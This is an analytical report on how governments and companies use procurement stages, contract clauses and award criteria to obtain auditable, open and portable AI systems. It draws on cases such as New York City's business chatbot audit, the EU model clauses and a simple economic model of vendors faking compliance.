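# Procurement requirements and preferences as a way to get open and auditable AI systems

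## What does a buyer ask for when it asks for open or auditable AI?

Procurement is how an organisation chooses and pays an outside supplier for goods or services. Governments, hospitals, schools and companies get most of their artificial intelligence (AI) this way. Besides a working product, some ask for a system that outsiders can inspect, one whose inner parts are public, or one they can later replace with a competitor's. The hope is that vendors who want the sale will change their products, perhaps for all customers, since a software firm would rather not maintain one version for California and another for Texas. Polsky and Doty (2024) make that argument for US cities and states in *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI*, and think purchasing may be among the most effective tools governments have for regulating AI.

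New York City's experience with a chatbot gives an idea of what these buyers want. In September 2023 the city's technology office launched a chatbot on Microsoft's cloud platform to answer business owners' questions about city rules. Building its foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000. Reporters tested it in 2024 and, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it told them that a shop could refuse cash, which city law forbids. The city took it down in early 2026.

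The technology office had maintained that its chatbot was more than 95% accurate. In the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), auditors recomputed the figure. The office had divided by the number of prompts its system recorded. When the auditors divided by the number of questions people asked, accuracy for August 2025 was between 84.8% and 92.7%. They also asked the chatbot the same question about business rubbish twice. It refused to answer the first time and gave a detailed answer the second, but the office's August report listed no inconsistent answers. When the auditors asked how the office had tested the chatbot, they received a one-page summary of a 2023 test, which had too little detail to support any judgement.

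The auditors had the counts they needed to check the accuracy claim, but they couldn't check the testing claim without test records. Auditability is the degree to which someone other than the vendor can get the access and records needed to test claims about a system. In New York a city office made the claims, but in most purchases a vendor makes them, and the buyer has to secure the records before it signs the contract.

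### The stages of a purchase

A city that wants a permit chatbot will often start with a market enquiry, usually a "request for information" that asks vendors what they can offer. The City of Boston's *Permitting Plan Review AI Request for Information* asked about AI tools for checking building plans and how they would connect to the platform the city will use for permits. It said that replying or not replying would have "no impact on the award of any future contracts". If a buyer says at this stage that it wants open AI, that is a stated preference and does not bind its choice of winning bid. Stating the preference can still do some good, because vendors learn what the buyer may ask for later.

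Next comes the solicitation, the formal invitation to compete. The City of Cupertino's *Cupertino Citywide AI Chatbot Solutions and Services* (2025) drew twenty-two firms onto its list of interested companies. The city attached a questionnaire about features, a service-level agreement and a software agreement, so vendors could see much of the deal before they bid. (Some purchases skip the competition, through a sole-source award to a single supplier or a "no-cost" pilot of the kind sought in the City of Oakland's *Request for Information (RFI)*.)

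How openness counts depends on whether the buyer invites bids or proposals. Under the City of Tucson's *Methods of Purchasing*, the city awards a contract put out for bids to the lowest qualified bidder that meets the specifications, and a contract put out for proposals to the offer it judges most advantageous under its evaluation criteria. In a lowest-price contest, openness therefore counts only if the city wrote it into the specifications, and a vendor gains nothing by offering more of it than they require.

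The specification sets out the requirements, which are conditions a product must meet for the buyer to purchase it. Whether a listed feature is actually a requirement depends on the wording. A solicitation from a US commonwealth, listed on the bidding site BidNet Direct, includes activity logs that the buyer can export for audit, secure interfaces to other systems and adjustable data retention under a heading for technical requirements. All of these are easy to check, but proposals need only "describe how the solution will provide" them. The evaluators therefore have to decide whether a vendor with no log export is disqualified or has only submitted a weaker proposal.

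At the scoring stage the evaluators apply award criteria, qualities that earn a bid points but do not exclude bids that lack them. The DC Office of Contracting and Procurement's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Procurement Handbook* (2025), written for agencies in Washington, DC, sets out the arithmetic. Technical factors carry up to 75 points and price up to 25. Reviewers rate each technical factor from 0 to 5, and the rating scales the points, so a 4 on a 40-point factor earns 32. For price the formula is:

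price score = 25 × (lowest price offered ÷ price of this bid)

How much a criterion can achieve depends on its weight. The Atlanta Regional Commission's *Request for Proposals* (2026), for case-management software rather than AI, gave a 20% weight to security, including audit trails, and 5% to interfaces, interoperability and performance together. Suppose a city used the DC formula and gave interoperability 5 points. A vendor whose chatbot locked the city in completely would score zero on interoperability, but would tie with a perfectly interoperable rival by bidding 20% less. The first vendor would earn 25 points for price, while the rival would earn 20 for price and 5 for interoperability. In DC, the total score is only a guide, and the contracting officer need not pick the highest-scoring bid.

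Some buyers set minimum scores for categories of criteria. Under the City of Toronto's *Request for Proposals*, a supplier that scores below the minimum in any category cannot advance. This makes each category much like a requirement, though a supplier can still miss one item and make up the points on others in the same category.

The contract makes the winning bidder's promises binding. Bidders in DC describe their system's training data, testing and known weaknesses in a form called an AI Factsheet. Under DC's contract addendum for AI systems, the winner attests that its Factsheet represents the system accurately, and must update it every year and within 30 days of any substantive change. The District may audit relevant work processes, services and documents, and the contractor must supply information and staff for the audit at no extra cost. These terms override any contrary licence terms,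 and breaking them is a material breach. Few states require this much. In *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Kim and Kesari analysed thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate and 5.3% dealt with transparency.

A clause also needs someone to enforce it. New York paid one consultancy $2.5 million under contracts that called for a roadmap, project plans and cost estimates for the website that housed the chatbot. The New York City Comptroller's auditors asked for these documents for months, and the technology office never produced evidence that it had received them. (The office replied that it had only wanted a high-level scan.)

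The buyer then needs an acceptance test to find out whether the product works before putting it into service, ideally while it can still refuse to pay. The City of Portland's *One conversation at a time* describes a pilot that would be a good model for such a test. Portland wanted a chatbot to direct people to the right kind of permit appointment. Staff took data from more than 2,400 real help-desk interactions, used AI to turn it into about 200 fictional questions, and had experts label each with the correct appointment. They could then measure the chatbot's accuracy against those labels. Colleagues also tried the chatbot behind a login page and rated its replies. Portland was developing its own tool, but a city could use the same questions to test any vendor's product.

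Renewal is the last stage at which a buyer can ask for changes. Tucson's 2026 chatbot solicitation offers one year with four annual renewal options (Civic IQ, *City of Tucson Automated Support Agents AI Chatbots and Related Solutions Services*, 2026), which gives the city four chances to ask for something better. Its bargaining power depends on whether it could switch vendors. Kim and Kesari note that some state contracts run for a decade or more, and that AI features also arrive through renewals of older software contracts, where nobody may have asked about AI.

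| Strength of demand | Where it usually enters | What happens to a vendor that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | Market enquiry, policy statements | Nothing |
| Award criterion | Scoring | It loses points, which a lower price can win back |
| Requirement | Specification, acceptance test | It loses the sale, if the buyer holds firm |
| Contract clause | Signed contract, renewal | It is in breach, if the buyer finds out and acts |

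### What a buyer can check

"Open", "auditable" and "interoperable" are too vague to score or enforce, but each breaks down into properties that a city could check in its permit chatbot.

| Wish | Property | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Auditable | Documentation | The vendor supplies its test questions and results as well as a summary |
| | Logs | The city exports a month of questions and answers and does its own counting |
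| | Test access | An outside tester can put any question to the live system, repeatedly |
| | Inspection rights | An auditor asks for a record or an interview and gets it |
| | Notice of model changes | The vendor's notices match the dates on which answers to a fixed set of questions shifted |
| Open | Weights | Anyone can download the model and run it |
| | Code | The code for training and running the model is public |
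| | Data | The training data is public, or a description of it is |
| | Licence | The terms allow any use, by any number of users |
| Interoperable | Data export | The city loads its exported records into a different product |
| | Standard interfaces | The city's permit software connects using published instructions |
| | Swappable model | The city puts another model behind the same chatbot and reruns its tests |

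Documentation is the easiest auditable property to ask for and the weakest on its own. The DC Office of Contracting and Procurement provides a sample factsheet filled in for a fictitious company. In it, the company says that users who decline an update to a new model cannot continue to use the system, and it offers to send the results of independent bias and accuracy studies on request. The company has answered every question, but the buyer still has nothing it could test. Real vendors can be less forthcoming. Polsky and Doty report that one seller of translation software called its accuracy figure proprietary during a competition in which the agency had to compare accuracy.

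Notice of model changes is a newer concern. A city can accept a chatbot in March and have a different one by June because the vendor has replaced the underlying model. DC's 30-day rule helps, but the addendum doesn't define "substantive change", and a vendor can give notice a month after the change and still comply. Inspection rights can also fall short, because the vendor of a permit chatbot has often built it on another company's model. DC's audit right covers that company only if it counts as a "relevant subcontractor".

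Interoperability here means the ability to connect a system to others, or replace it, without the vendor's cooperation. An interface alone may not make a system replaceable, because a chatbot can connect to the permit database and still store the city's prompts, test questions and conversation records in a format no other product can read. Portland's team kept its prompts and tests as reusable tools, so it could consider using different AI models to cut costs and gain control. DC asks for a transition plan in advance, and for its data to be returned or deleted when the contract ends. A city that wants to switch products benefits from having the data returned rather than deleted.

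### Degrees of openness

Openness comes in degrees because a model has several parts, and a developer can publish some and keep others private. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights but not the training data or code. The developer of a fully open model publishes the weights, architecture, code and training data. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta released the weights and architecture of LLaMA-2, which the European Union does not recognise as open source, while the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has released fully open models.

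The best-known formal definition falls between these two. It is the Open Source AI Definition, version 1.0 of which was published in October 2024 by the Open Source Initiative, the organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. It requires the developer to let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and to release the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information". The developer can keep the data itself private, but must give enough detail about it for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. That means a complete description of all the training data, including any the developer cannot share, and a list of where to get whatever is public or for sale.

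That concession is the main point of dispute. FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025) reports that the lack of a requirement for open training data was among the chief complaints when the definition came out, and that some critics doubted the term "open source" could apply to AI at all. Their best argument is that weights are a product of the data, much as a working program is a product of its source code, and nobody would call a program open source if its author published only a description of the code. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) gives a largely legal answer. Patients may agree to the use of their records in training but not to publication, and European copyright law lets developers train on some protected works without letting them redistribute those works. Both sides have a point, and a buyer need not settle the dispute. A city that wants to search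 the training data itself needs the data and should ask for a fully open model. If it mainly wants to know where the data came from, a good description may be enough.

The initiative treats its definition as a threshold that a system either meets or does not, while others prefer a scale. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) compares the definition with a six-step gradient proposed by the researcher Irene Solaiman and with the Model Openness Framework, which sorts models into three classes by the parts their developers release. US federal contract terms have their own legal definitions. Buyers can readily use a threshold as a requirement and a scale as an award criterion. If a buyer asks only for "open" AI, vendors can choose a definition they already meet.

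The licence needs separate attention because many developers call a model open source while limiting its commercial use or the number of users, as the Open Source Initiative complains. The published model may also differ from the one the buyer had in mind. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) points out that firms often release the weights of an older or lighter version and keep the leading one closed.

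### Why the wishes come apart

An AI system can be open without being auditable. Suppose a vendor builds the permit chatbot on an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers. Anyone can download the model, but only the vendor can see what residents asked last month, what instructions it wrote for the model, which city documents the chatbot consults, and whether the version now running is the published one. Public weights would not have given New York's auditors the counts they used to correct the accuracy figure. Publishing the weights also doesn't disclose the training data, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that users cannot reproduce the model from scratch without that data and the training code.

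A closed system, however, can be quite auditable by contract. Under terms like DC's, a city could monitor the accuracy of a chatbot whose weights it will never see, demand records and question the vendor's staff. But these rights belong to one customer, they normally last only as long as the contract, and a resident who got bad advice about a permit cannot use them. Once weights are public, anyone with the skill and computing power can study them, including people the vendor would never have given access.

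Interoperability is also separate from openness. A city might switch freely between two closed models through a common interface, or run an open model inside a chatbot product that the city cannot switch away from.

When buyers ask for open, auditable or interoperable AI, vendors may change the product, change only the paperwork, or change neither. The simplest item in the table is logs that the city can export. A vendor that lacks this feature might build it, and might then ship it to every customer, including those who never asked. It might instead tick "yes" on the questionnaire, knowing that few cities ever try the export button. Or it might leave the box blank, cut its price and win the contract anyway.

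## What do AI buyers now write into their contracts?

A city buying a permit chatbot can now base its AI terms on existing texts, such as a set of European model clauses, an engineering association's standard for buying AI, or Chile's bidding templates. US federal agencies must follow a budget office memorandum, British departments have a procurement policy note, and private companies mostly send their suppliers a questionnaire. Buyers who use these texts ask for a fair amount of auditability, some portability and very little openness.

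| Instrument | Audit | Openness | Portability | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU model clauses, high-risk version | One audit a year, or after a substantial change | Source code and training data, as an option | Vendor hands over data sets and logs | Vendors that sign a contract containing them |
| US memorandum M-25-22 | Agencies test and monitor what they buy | No demand for open weights | Data and model portability | Federal agencies |
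| IEEE 3119-2025 | Evaluation before purchase, monitoring after | Left to the buyer | Left to the buyer | Nobody, unless a buyer adopts it |
| Chile's bidding templates | Transparency and explainability | Left to the agency | Left to the agency | Bidders in tenders that use them |
| UK guidance | Bidders may have to disclose AI use | A general technology code favours open source | The same code favours open standards | Central government bodies |
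| Private questionnaires | Reports and certificates from outside assessors | Rarely raised | Varies | Vendors, if the answers go into the contract |

### The European model clauses

The most detailed of these texts began as standard terms that Amsterdam wrote in 2018 for buying algorithmic systems. The city had to be transparent to its citizens and needed its suppliers' help, so it wanted technical transparency, procedural transparency and explainability from them (Prinsen and Naves, 2023, *Instruments for trustworthy Algorithmic Systems*). Jeroen Naves, a Dutch lawyer, then rewrote the terms for use across the EU and added duties from the proposed AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The parts on risk management, logs and accuracy come largely from the Act, and the rights to data come largely from Amsterdam's terms (Naves, 2023, *Drafting standard clauses for the procurement of AI*). The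 EU clauses came out in September 2023. The March 2025 revision has a full version for high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, and a light version for the rest.

Article 20 of the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) lets the buyer conduct an audit once per calendar year or in relation to any substantial modification. The vendor must provide information, make staff available for interviews and give access to its premises. The buyer pays the auditor, and also pays the vendor a reasonable fee unless the audit finds a breach. The buyer may publish the conclusions, so residents can also benefit from its right to audit. The vendor must also supply its test logs and its test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, which are the kind of records New York's auditors lacked.

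One optional paragraph in the clauses requires the vendor to also provide source code and data sets when the buyer has to explain a decision to someone affected by it. Another option lets the buyer publish the technical documentation, for example in a public register. The clauses do not require open weights, and they leave the right to run or modify the model to the main contract.

Under the portability terms, the vendor must hand over the buyer's data sets on request, in a common file format the buyer chooses, and the logs when the contract ends. The vendor must also hand over its own training data unless an annex excludes it, and most vendors will presumably want that exclusion. The buyer could take its records to a new vendor, but it would have no clear claim to the instructions the old vendor wrote for the model.

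Chatbots built on another company's model raise a further difficulty. The article on data governance assumes that the vendor or its subcontractors have full access to the training data. A small chatbot firm doesn't have that access, so it would need the same promises from the model's developer. The model clauses include no general "flow-down" duty, which would require the vendor to impose the same terms on its suppliers.

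The 2025 revision of the EU model clauses for AI procurement differs from the September 2023 draft in ways that matter to an auditor, although Albert Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, considers it really minor. The draft, which Naves (2023) set out for comment in *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, made a quality management system and a conformity assessment optional, and both are now standard. The vendor carries out the conformity assessment itself, so it resembles self-attestation, a vendor's own signed statement that it meets a requirement. The duty to help explain how the system reached a particular output went from standard to optional. The draft also required enough transparency for the buyer to understand how the system functions, whereas the current text requires enough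 to interpret its output.

A permit chatbot would probably not count as high-risk, so its buyer would start from the light version. The light version has no audit section, according to the Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map*, which compares the two versions article by article. Sanchez-Graells expected in 2023 that most AI purchases would fall under the light version, and warned that a buyer who knew only that version could ask for too little.

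The clauses bind nobody until a buyer puts them in a contract, and there is little evidence that buyers do. In its *Newsletter Vergaberecht September 2025* (2025), the law firm ADVANT Beiten wrote that practice varies considerably between member states. DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2025) raises doubts about uptake, since few AI buyers have more bargaining power than the vendor and many simply subscribe to a large vendor's service. By contrast, *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the clauses as fast becoming a source of best practice for private contracts. The Oregon State Bar article makes the same claim in nearly the same words. It cites law firms that think private companies could use the clauses, which is not evidence that they do. According to the clauses' official commentary, quoted by datenrecht.ch,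 only parts of them are suitable for private organisations.

### A clause with the numbers left out

Article 8 of the high-risk version covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 1 requires the vendor to supply a system that achieves an "appropriate level" of each and performs consistently. Paragraph 2 refers to Annex G for the accuracy levels and how to measure them, and paragraph 3 refers to Annex H for the security measures the vendor must take before delivery. Under paragraph 4, any AI Act requirements on the same subjects still apply.

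Annex G consists of one instruction to the buyer: "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." Annex H has a similar instruction and two paragraphs of aims, under which the system should resist tampering and be as resilient as possible to errors. It lists possible measures, including defences against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to mislead the model. Neither annex contains a test or a threshold. The 2023 draft of Article 8 at least required "security by design and by default", but the 2025 text omits that phrase.

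Sanchez-Graells calls Article 8 an empty shell. He expects buyers to fill the annexes by citing a technical standard, negotiating with the vendor, or asking bidders to propose their own levels. In each case, someone other than the buyer ends up setting the rule. A few highly skilled buyers could write good annexes, but they would hardly have needed the model clauses. Other buyers may think that attaching the clauses solves the problem. He wants a library of worked options for each annex. He also wants an independent authority to approve AI purchases and certify the standards behind them.

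The Public Buyers Community's *EU model contractual AI clauses* leaves so much to the buyer because organisations are meant to judge case by case whether the clauses are sufficient and proportionate, and to customise them. The drafters also knew about the vagueness. When Naves held workshops on the clauses in 2023, one of the questions for participants was what to do about the Act's "vague terms".

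This is a good reason as far as numbers go. An accuracy of 90% may be tolerable in a chatbot that directs builders to the right form but alarming in a system that decides who gets disability benefits. The right measure also depends on the use, because plain accuracy treats a missed tumour and a false alarm as equally bad. An ambitious figure in a model contract could also do harm. *Contract clauses*, guidance from the Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that works on public purchasing, warns that unrealistic expectations about accuracy and transparency can prolong negotiations or make them fail.

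Suppose the city fills in Annex G itself. It might require the chatbot to answer at least 180 of 200 questions correctly, using questions that staff wrote and the vendor has never seen. Refusals count as errors, staff mark the answers, and the city repeats the test with new questions whenever the model changes. That would have settled New York's dispute about what to divide by. But 200 questions leave a good deal to chance. For a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, the standard error of the measured accuracy is:

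√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.021

This is about two percentage points, and such a chatbot would fail nearly half of these tests by chance. It would need a true accuracy of about 93% to pass at least nineteen times in twenty. A vendor with a statistician will notice this and ask for a lower pass mark, and a small city may not know how much it gives up by agreeing.

A blank annex also weakens the audit right. After an audit, the buyer can set a deadline for repairing defects, and a vendor that misses it is in default. If Annex G requires a score of 180, a score of 160 is plainly a defect. If the annex is blank, the auditor can only argue that 160 is not "appropriate", which the vendor can dispute.

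Sanchez-Graells has the stronger argument, at least on accuracy. The need to tailor the figures doesn't explain why the drafters offer no sample annex for a chatbot or a fraud detector that buyers could adapt. But he goes too far in calling the clauses as a whole primarily an empty shell, because the annex on technical documentation is long and specific. A buyer that signed the clauses with Annex G blank would still get good records of the system's accuracy, but the contract wouldn't specify how accurate the system had to be.

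Sanchez-Graells points out in *More model contractual AI clauses* that the contract clauses of the Society for Computers and Law, a British association, also depend on schedules without default text. In *Beyond the Buzzwords*, O'Connell defends the EU clauses as building blocks but accepts that procurement officers must turn them into specifications and award criteria themselves.

### Instructions to government buyers

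In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending and management, issued memorandum M-25-22. It is addressed to agencies, so it affects vendors only through the contracts agencies write. One of its main aims is to avoid lock-in, and agencies are to seek terms on knowledge transfer, portable data and models, clear licensing and transparent pricing. They must also stop vendors from using non-public government data to train commercial models without the agency's consent. The memorandum covers renewals as well as new purchases, but it excludes AI embedded in common commercial products such as word processors, and a good deal of AI reaches agencies that way.

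M-25-22 binds agencies but doesn't give them contract wording, so an agency can comply with it using strong or weak terms. The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, has written its own clause, GSAR 552.239-7001. CGP (2026), a contractors' group, argues that applying the clause's documentation duties too broadly would defeat the intent of M-25-22, which calls for "clear and specific requirements" that make it easy for vendors to offer advanced AI.

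IEEE 3119-2025, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, guides public buyers through defining the problem, evaluating the vendor and the product, negotiating the contract and monitoring it. A buyer that followed these steps would have to consider what level of accuracy is acceptable before meeting a salesperson, which is also when Annex G should be written. The standard can't specify that figure, and it doesn't make open weights a condition of purchase. Uptake is hard to measure because a buyer can follow the process without mentioning it in the contract.

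Chile put its terms into standard bidding templates for AI and data science projects, which ChileCompra, the central purchasing body, developed with the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez and BID Lab, a development bank's innovation arm. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* lists the templates' requirements as transparency, privacy, non-discrimination and explainability. Chile's comptroller general reviews standard templates of this kind once, so agencies that use them don't need a separate review for each tender. This gives busy agencies a practical reason to use the stricter text, which the EU clauses don't offer. More than 850 public bodies were buying through ChileCompra's platform by 2014, but the OECD gives no figure for tenders that used the AI templates.

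British guidance is less demanding. The UK government's *PPN 017 Improving transparency of AI use in procurement* (2025) has applied since February 2025 and restates a 2024 note without changing policy. Much of it concerns suppliers that use AI to write their bids. Departments can ask bidders whether they did so and whether the service offered will use AI. The answers may help buyers ask better questions, but they don't give buyers a right to test anything. For openness and portability, departments have to rely on the government's general Technology Code of Practice, which favours open source and open standards but predates the current wave of AI.

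A small city might get more from a short list of terms. A handout from the Open Contracting Partnership (2026) recommends open interfaces, open standards, a paid pilot and a termination clause of 60 to 90 days. With those terms, a city could try the permit chatbot, connect it to its own software and leave within about three months if it disappointed. The handout also tells buyers to describe the problem, let vendors propose solutions and avoid naming particular models or technologies. That is sensible advice against favouritism, but it is in some tension with a demand for open weights, which concerns how the product is made. A buyer that wanted to follow the advice and still encourage open weights could make them an award criterion.

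### What private companies ask for

A bank or hospital group that buys AI usually begins with a security questionnaire, sometimes hundreds of questions long. Most questions are about encryption, staff access, incidents and subcontractors. Newer versions also cover whether the vendor trains models on customer data and whose models it uses. Vendors get tired of answering and send documents from outside assessors instead.

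In American business software, buyers most often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a vendor's controls over security and, if the vendor wishes, other matters such as privacy. Some buyers now also ask for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organisation manages AI. This is third-party certification, in which an outside assessor, often chosen and paid by the vendor, finds that a requirement is met.

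A SOC 2 report can help a buyer judge who can read its staff's conversations with a chatbot, and an ISO 42001 certificate indicates that somebody at the vendor is responsible for assessing AI risks. Neither involves testing the chatbot's answers, so a vendor could hold both and sell a product that gets one question in five wrong. They also don't make the system more open or easier to replace. The vendor's answers to the questionnaire are hard to enforce unless the buyer writes them into the contract.

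### What the law already requires

For high-risk systems in Europe, contracts for now impose some of the duties that legislation was meant to impose. The AI Act's duties on accuracy, logging and documentation were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). According to the commentary on the model clauses, quoted by the Oregon State Bar, the clauses are meant to apply until the Act is fully applicable, so the delay extends their use by at least sixteen months. Some duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers must give information to firms that build on their models, which helps the chatbot's vendor more directly than the city.

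American state laws target the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers (November 2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. An Illinois law that takes effect the same day is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as Morrison Foerster (July 2026) explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

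A city may eventually learn something from these audits about the company behind its chatbot's model. It will not learn whether the chatbot gives correct advice about building permits, because that also depends on the vendor's instructions and the city's own documents. The city still needs terms in its own contract that let it check the advice or take its records to another supplier.

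## When does a customer's demand make a vendor change its product?

When a city demands exportable logs from a vendor whose permit chatbot lacks them, the vendor can refuse, claim to comply without changing the product, build a separate version for the buyers who insist, or change the standard product for everyone. Only the last option produces a spillover, meaning a change that reaches customers who never asked for it. People who hope to change the AI market through purchasing are counting on such spillovers.

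A simple model can show when each choice pays. Let R be the vendor's profit from the buyers who make the demand, before the cost of meeting it. A real change has a one-off cost of K, keeping a separate version costs V, and offering the change to everyone brings a net loss of X. Paperwork costs d. If the vendor fakes compliance, the buyer catches it with probability q, and the vendor then loses P.

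| Vendor's choice | Payoff | Example, q = 0.1 | Example, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Comply on paper | R − d − qP | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| Build a separate version | R − K − V | 3 | 3 |
| Change the product for everyone | R − K − X | 5 | 5 |

The example uses R = 10, K = 4, V = 3, X = 1, d = 0.5 and P = 12, which are illustrative numbers, not estimates for any real vendor.

R appears in every payoff except refusal, so it cancels out of the choice between faking and building. A real change beats paper compliance when:

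K + min(V, X) < d + qP

Here min(V, X) is the smaller of V and X. In the example, the left side is 5 and the right side is 0.5 + 12q, so faking is no longer worthwhile once q exceeds 0.375. The vendor therefore fakes the export button if it thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the city will try it, but builds a working one if it thinks the chance is one in two.

The vendor extends the change to its other customers when the cost of doing so (X) is less than the cost of maintaining separate versions (V). In the example, giving everyone the export button costs the vendor 1 and maintaining versions with and without it costs 3, so everyone gets it. X can be negative if other customers would pay extra for the feature.

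A larger buyer brings a larger R, which makes refusal more costly but discourages faking only if P also rises. If R doubles to 20 and P stays at 12, the vendor still fakes whenever q is below 0.375. But P often rises with R, because a vendor that loses the contract loses the profit on it. The 12 in the example could be the lost profit of 10 plus 2 in damages and embarrassment. Doubling R would then raise P to 22, and the vendor would fake only when q is below about 0.2.

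For a small buyer, with R at 4 and the other numbers unchanged, a real change would lose the vendor money. The vendor fakes the change if q is below about 0.29 and doesn't bid if q is higher, so a small city can't get the feature on its own, however carefully it checks. But if three such cities ask for the same feature, R is 12 and the vendor pays K only once. It would then earn 7 by building the feature for everyone, provided the cities also check.

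The model's predictions differ considerably depending on what buyers ask for. Exportable logs are cheap to build and other customers may like them, so K and X are both low. Portability has a higher X, because any customer that can leave easily might do so, and the vendor may prefer to offer it only to buyers who insist. Open weights are harder still to obtain, because a developer that publishes its weights gives away much of what it sells and can't limit publication to one customer. Few buyers are large enough to make that worthwhile. A requirement for open weights will therefore mostly select vendors that already publish them, though it still sends those vendors some money.

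The argument that purchasing changes products for everyone also depends on separate versions being expensive, which may not be true for the largest AI companies. Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD's Biggest AI Deal Yet* describes Claude Gov, a family of models that Anthropic built for classified networks, and xAI's Grok for Government. A company that already runs a government version can add a feature to it without changing its commercial product.

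### What the model leaves out

The model has a single vendor, but vendors usually compete, and competition can make faking more attractive. At q = 0.1, complying costs the honest vendor 5, while faking has an expected cost of 1.7. The faker can therefore underbid the honest vendor by up to 3.3 without earning a lower expected profit. If the buyer can't tell the products apart, the honest vendor may pay for the change and then lose the contract.

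The economist George Akerlof described the general problem in his 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"*, using second-hand cars as the example. Suppose a city would pay $100,000 for a chatbot with trustworthy records and $60,000 for one without, and half of the vendors sell each kind. A city that can't tell which is which will offer about $80,000. If the better chatbot costs $85,000 to supply, its vendors drop out. The city then realises that only the worse kind remains and cuts its offer to $60,000. Both sides would have gained from a sale of the better chatbot at $90,000, but no vendor could prove that its records were trustworthy.

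This gives honest vendors a reason to welcome tests, because a test lets them charge for quality. A refund guarantee can also help, since a vendor that knows its records are poor would be reluctant to offer one. A signed statement that the records are trustworthy is less useful, because a vendor with poor records can sign it almost as easily as one with good records.

The second omission is coordination among suppliers. An auditable chatbot is worth more if auditors know how to examine it. Auditors won't train for this work until buyers pay for it, buyers won't ask for audits that nobody can carry out, and vendors won't build test access that nobody uses. A government can break this deadlock by committing to buy audited systems, and private buyers can then hire the same auditors. In the model's terms, this lowers K and raises q for everyone.

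Simcoe and Toffel (2014) make this argument in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* and find support for it in Californian cities' rules for their own buildings. They also cite earlier research by Kenneth Corts, who found that more local filling stations began to supply ethanol when governments bought cars that run on either petrol or ethanol. Private drivers could then buy the ethanol too.

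Switching costs weaken the buyer's position after it signs. A city can choose another vendor before signing, but after two years its staff have learned the product, its forms link to it and its records are in the vendor's format. If the city then finds that the export button doesn't work, it may complain and stay. The vendor then loses perhaps 2 in damages and embarrassment instead of 12. It gains 7.5 by faking the change, even if it is certain that the city will catch it, compared with 5 for a real change. More auditing therefore wouldn't help this city, which needs a way to leave. This is one reason to treat portability as a condition for enforcing the rest of the contract.

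Dependence on a vendor can weaken even the largest buyers. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that US commanders had come to depend heavily on Claude, Anthropic's model. According to the report, if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use government powers, which cities lack, to keep it until a replacement was available.

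### How big a customer is the government?

Public-sector customers account for about one or two per cent of Anthropic's revenue. The company's head of public sector said in court filings that its public-sector revenue had been on course to approach $500 million in 2026, according to domain-b's *Anthropic sues to block Pentagon blacklist, warns of multibillion-dollar revenue collapse*. The investor-data site Sacra reports that customers who each spent at least $100,000 contributed $26.1 billion, or 74%, of Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September 2026. That implies total revenue of about $35 billion, of which $500 million is 1.4%.

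The share for the whole of 2026 would probably be lower, because Anthropic is growing so fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. But some government use reaches Anthropic through other firms' products and may not be counted in the public-sector figure. Neither correction would make governments a dominant customer. According to Sacra, Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so each brought in, on average, more than three times the projected revenue from all governments together. Anthropic would therefore have more reason to improve its logs for one of those five than for any city.

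There is less evidence about Anthropic's main rivals. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, as Dawn reported. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, so it could have brought in at most about $100 million a year, which is hardly enough to make a company of its size redesign its main product.

Some vendors depend on governments far more. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and agencies, got about 53.7% of its 2025 revenue, or $2.4 billion, from government contracts, according to TBR's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*. A firm like that can't easily refuse its government customers. The same may be true of a small company that sells permit chatbots to cities, even if it builds them on a model from OpenAI. Cities might therefore get real changes to what the company controls, such as logs, exports and test access,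 but very little change to the underlying model.

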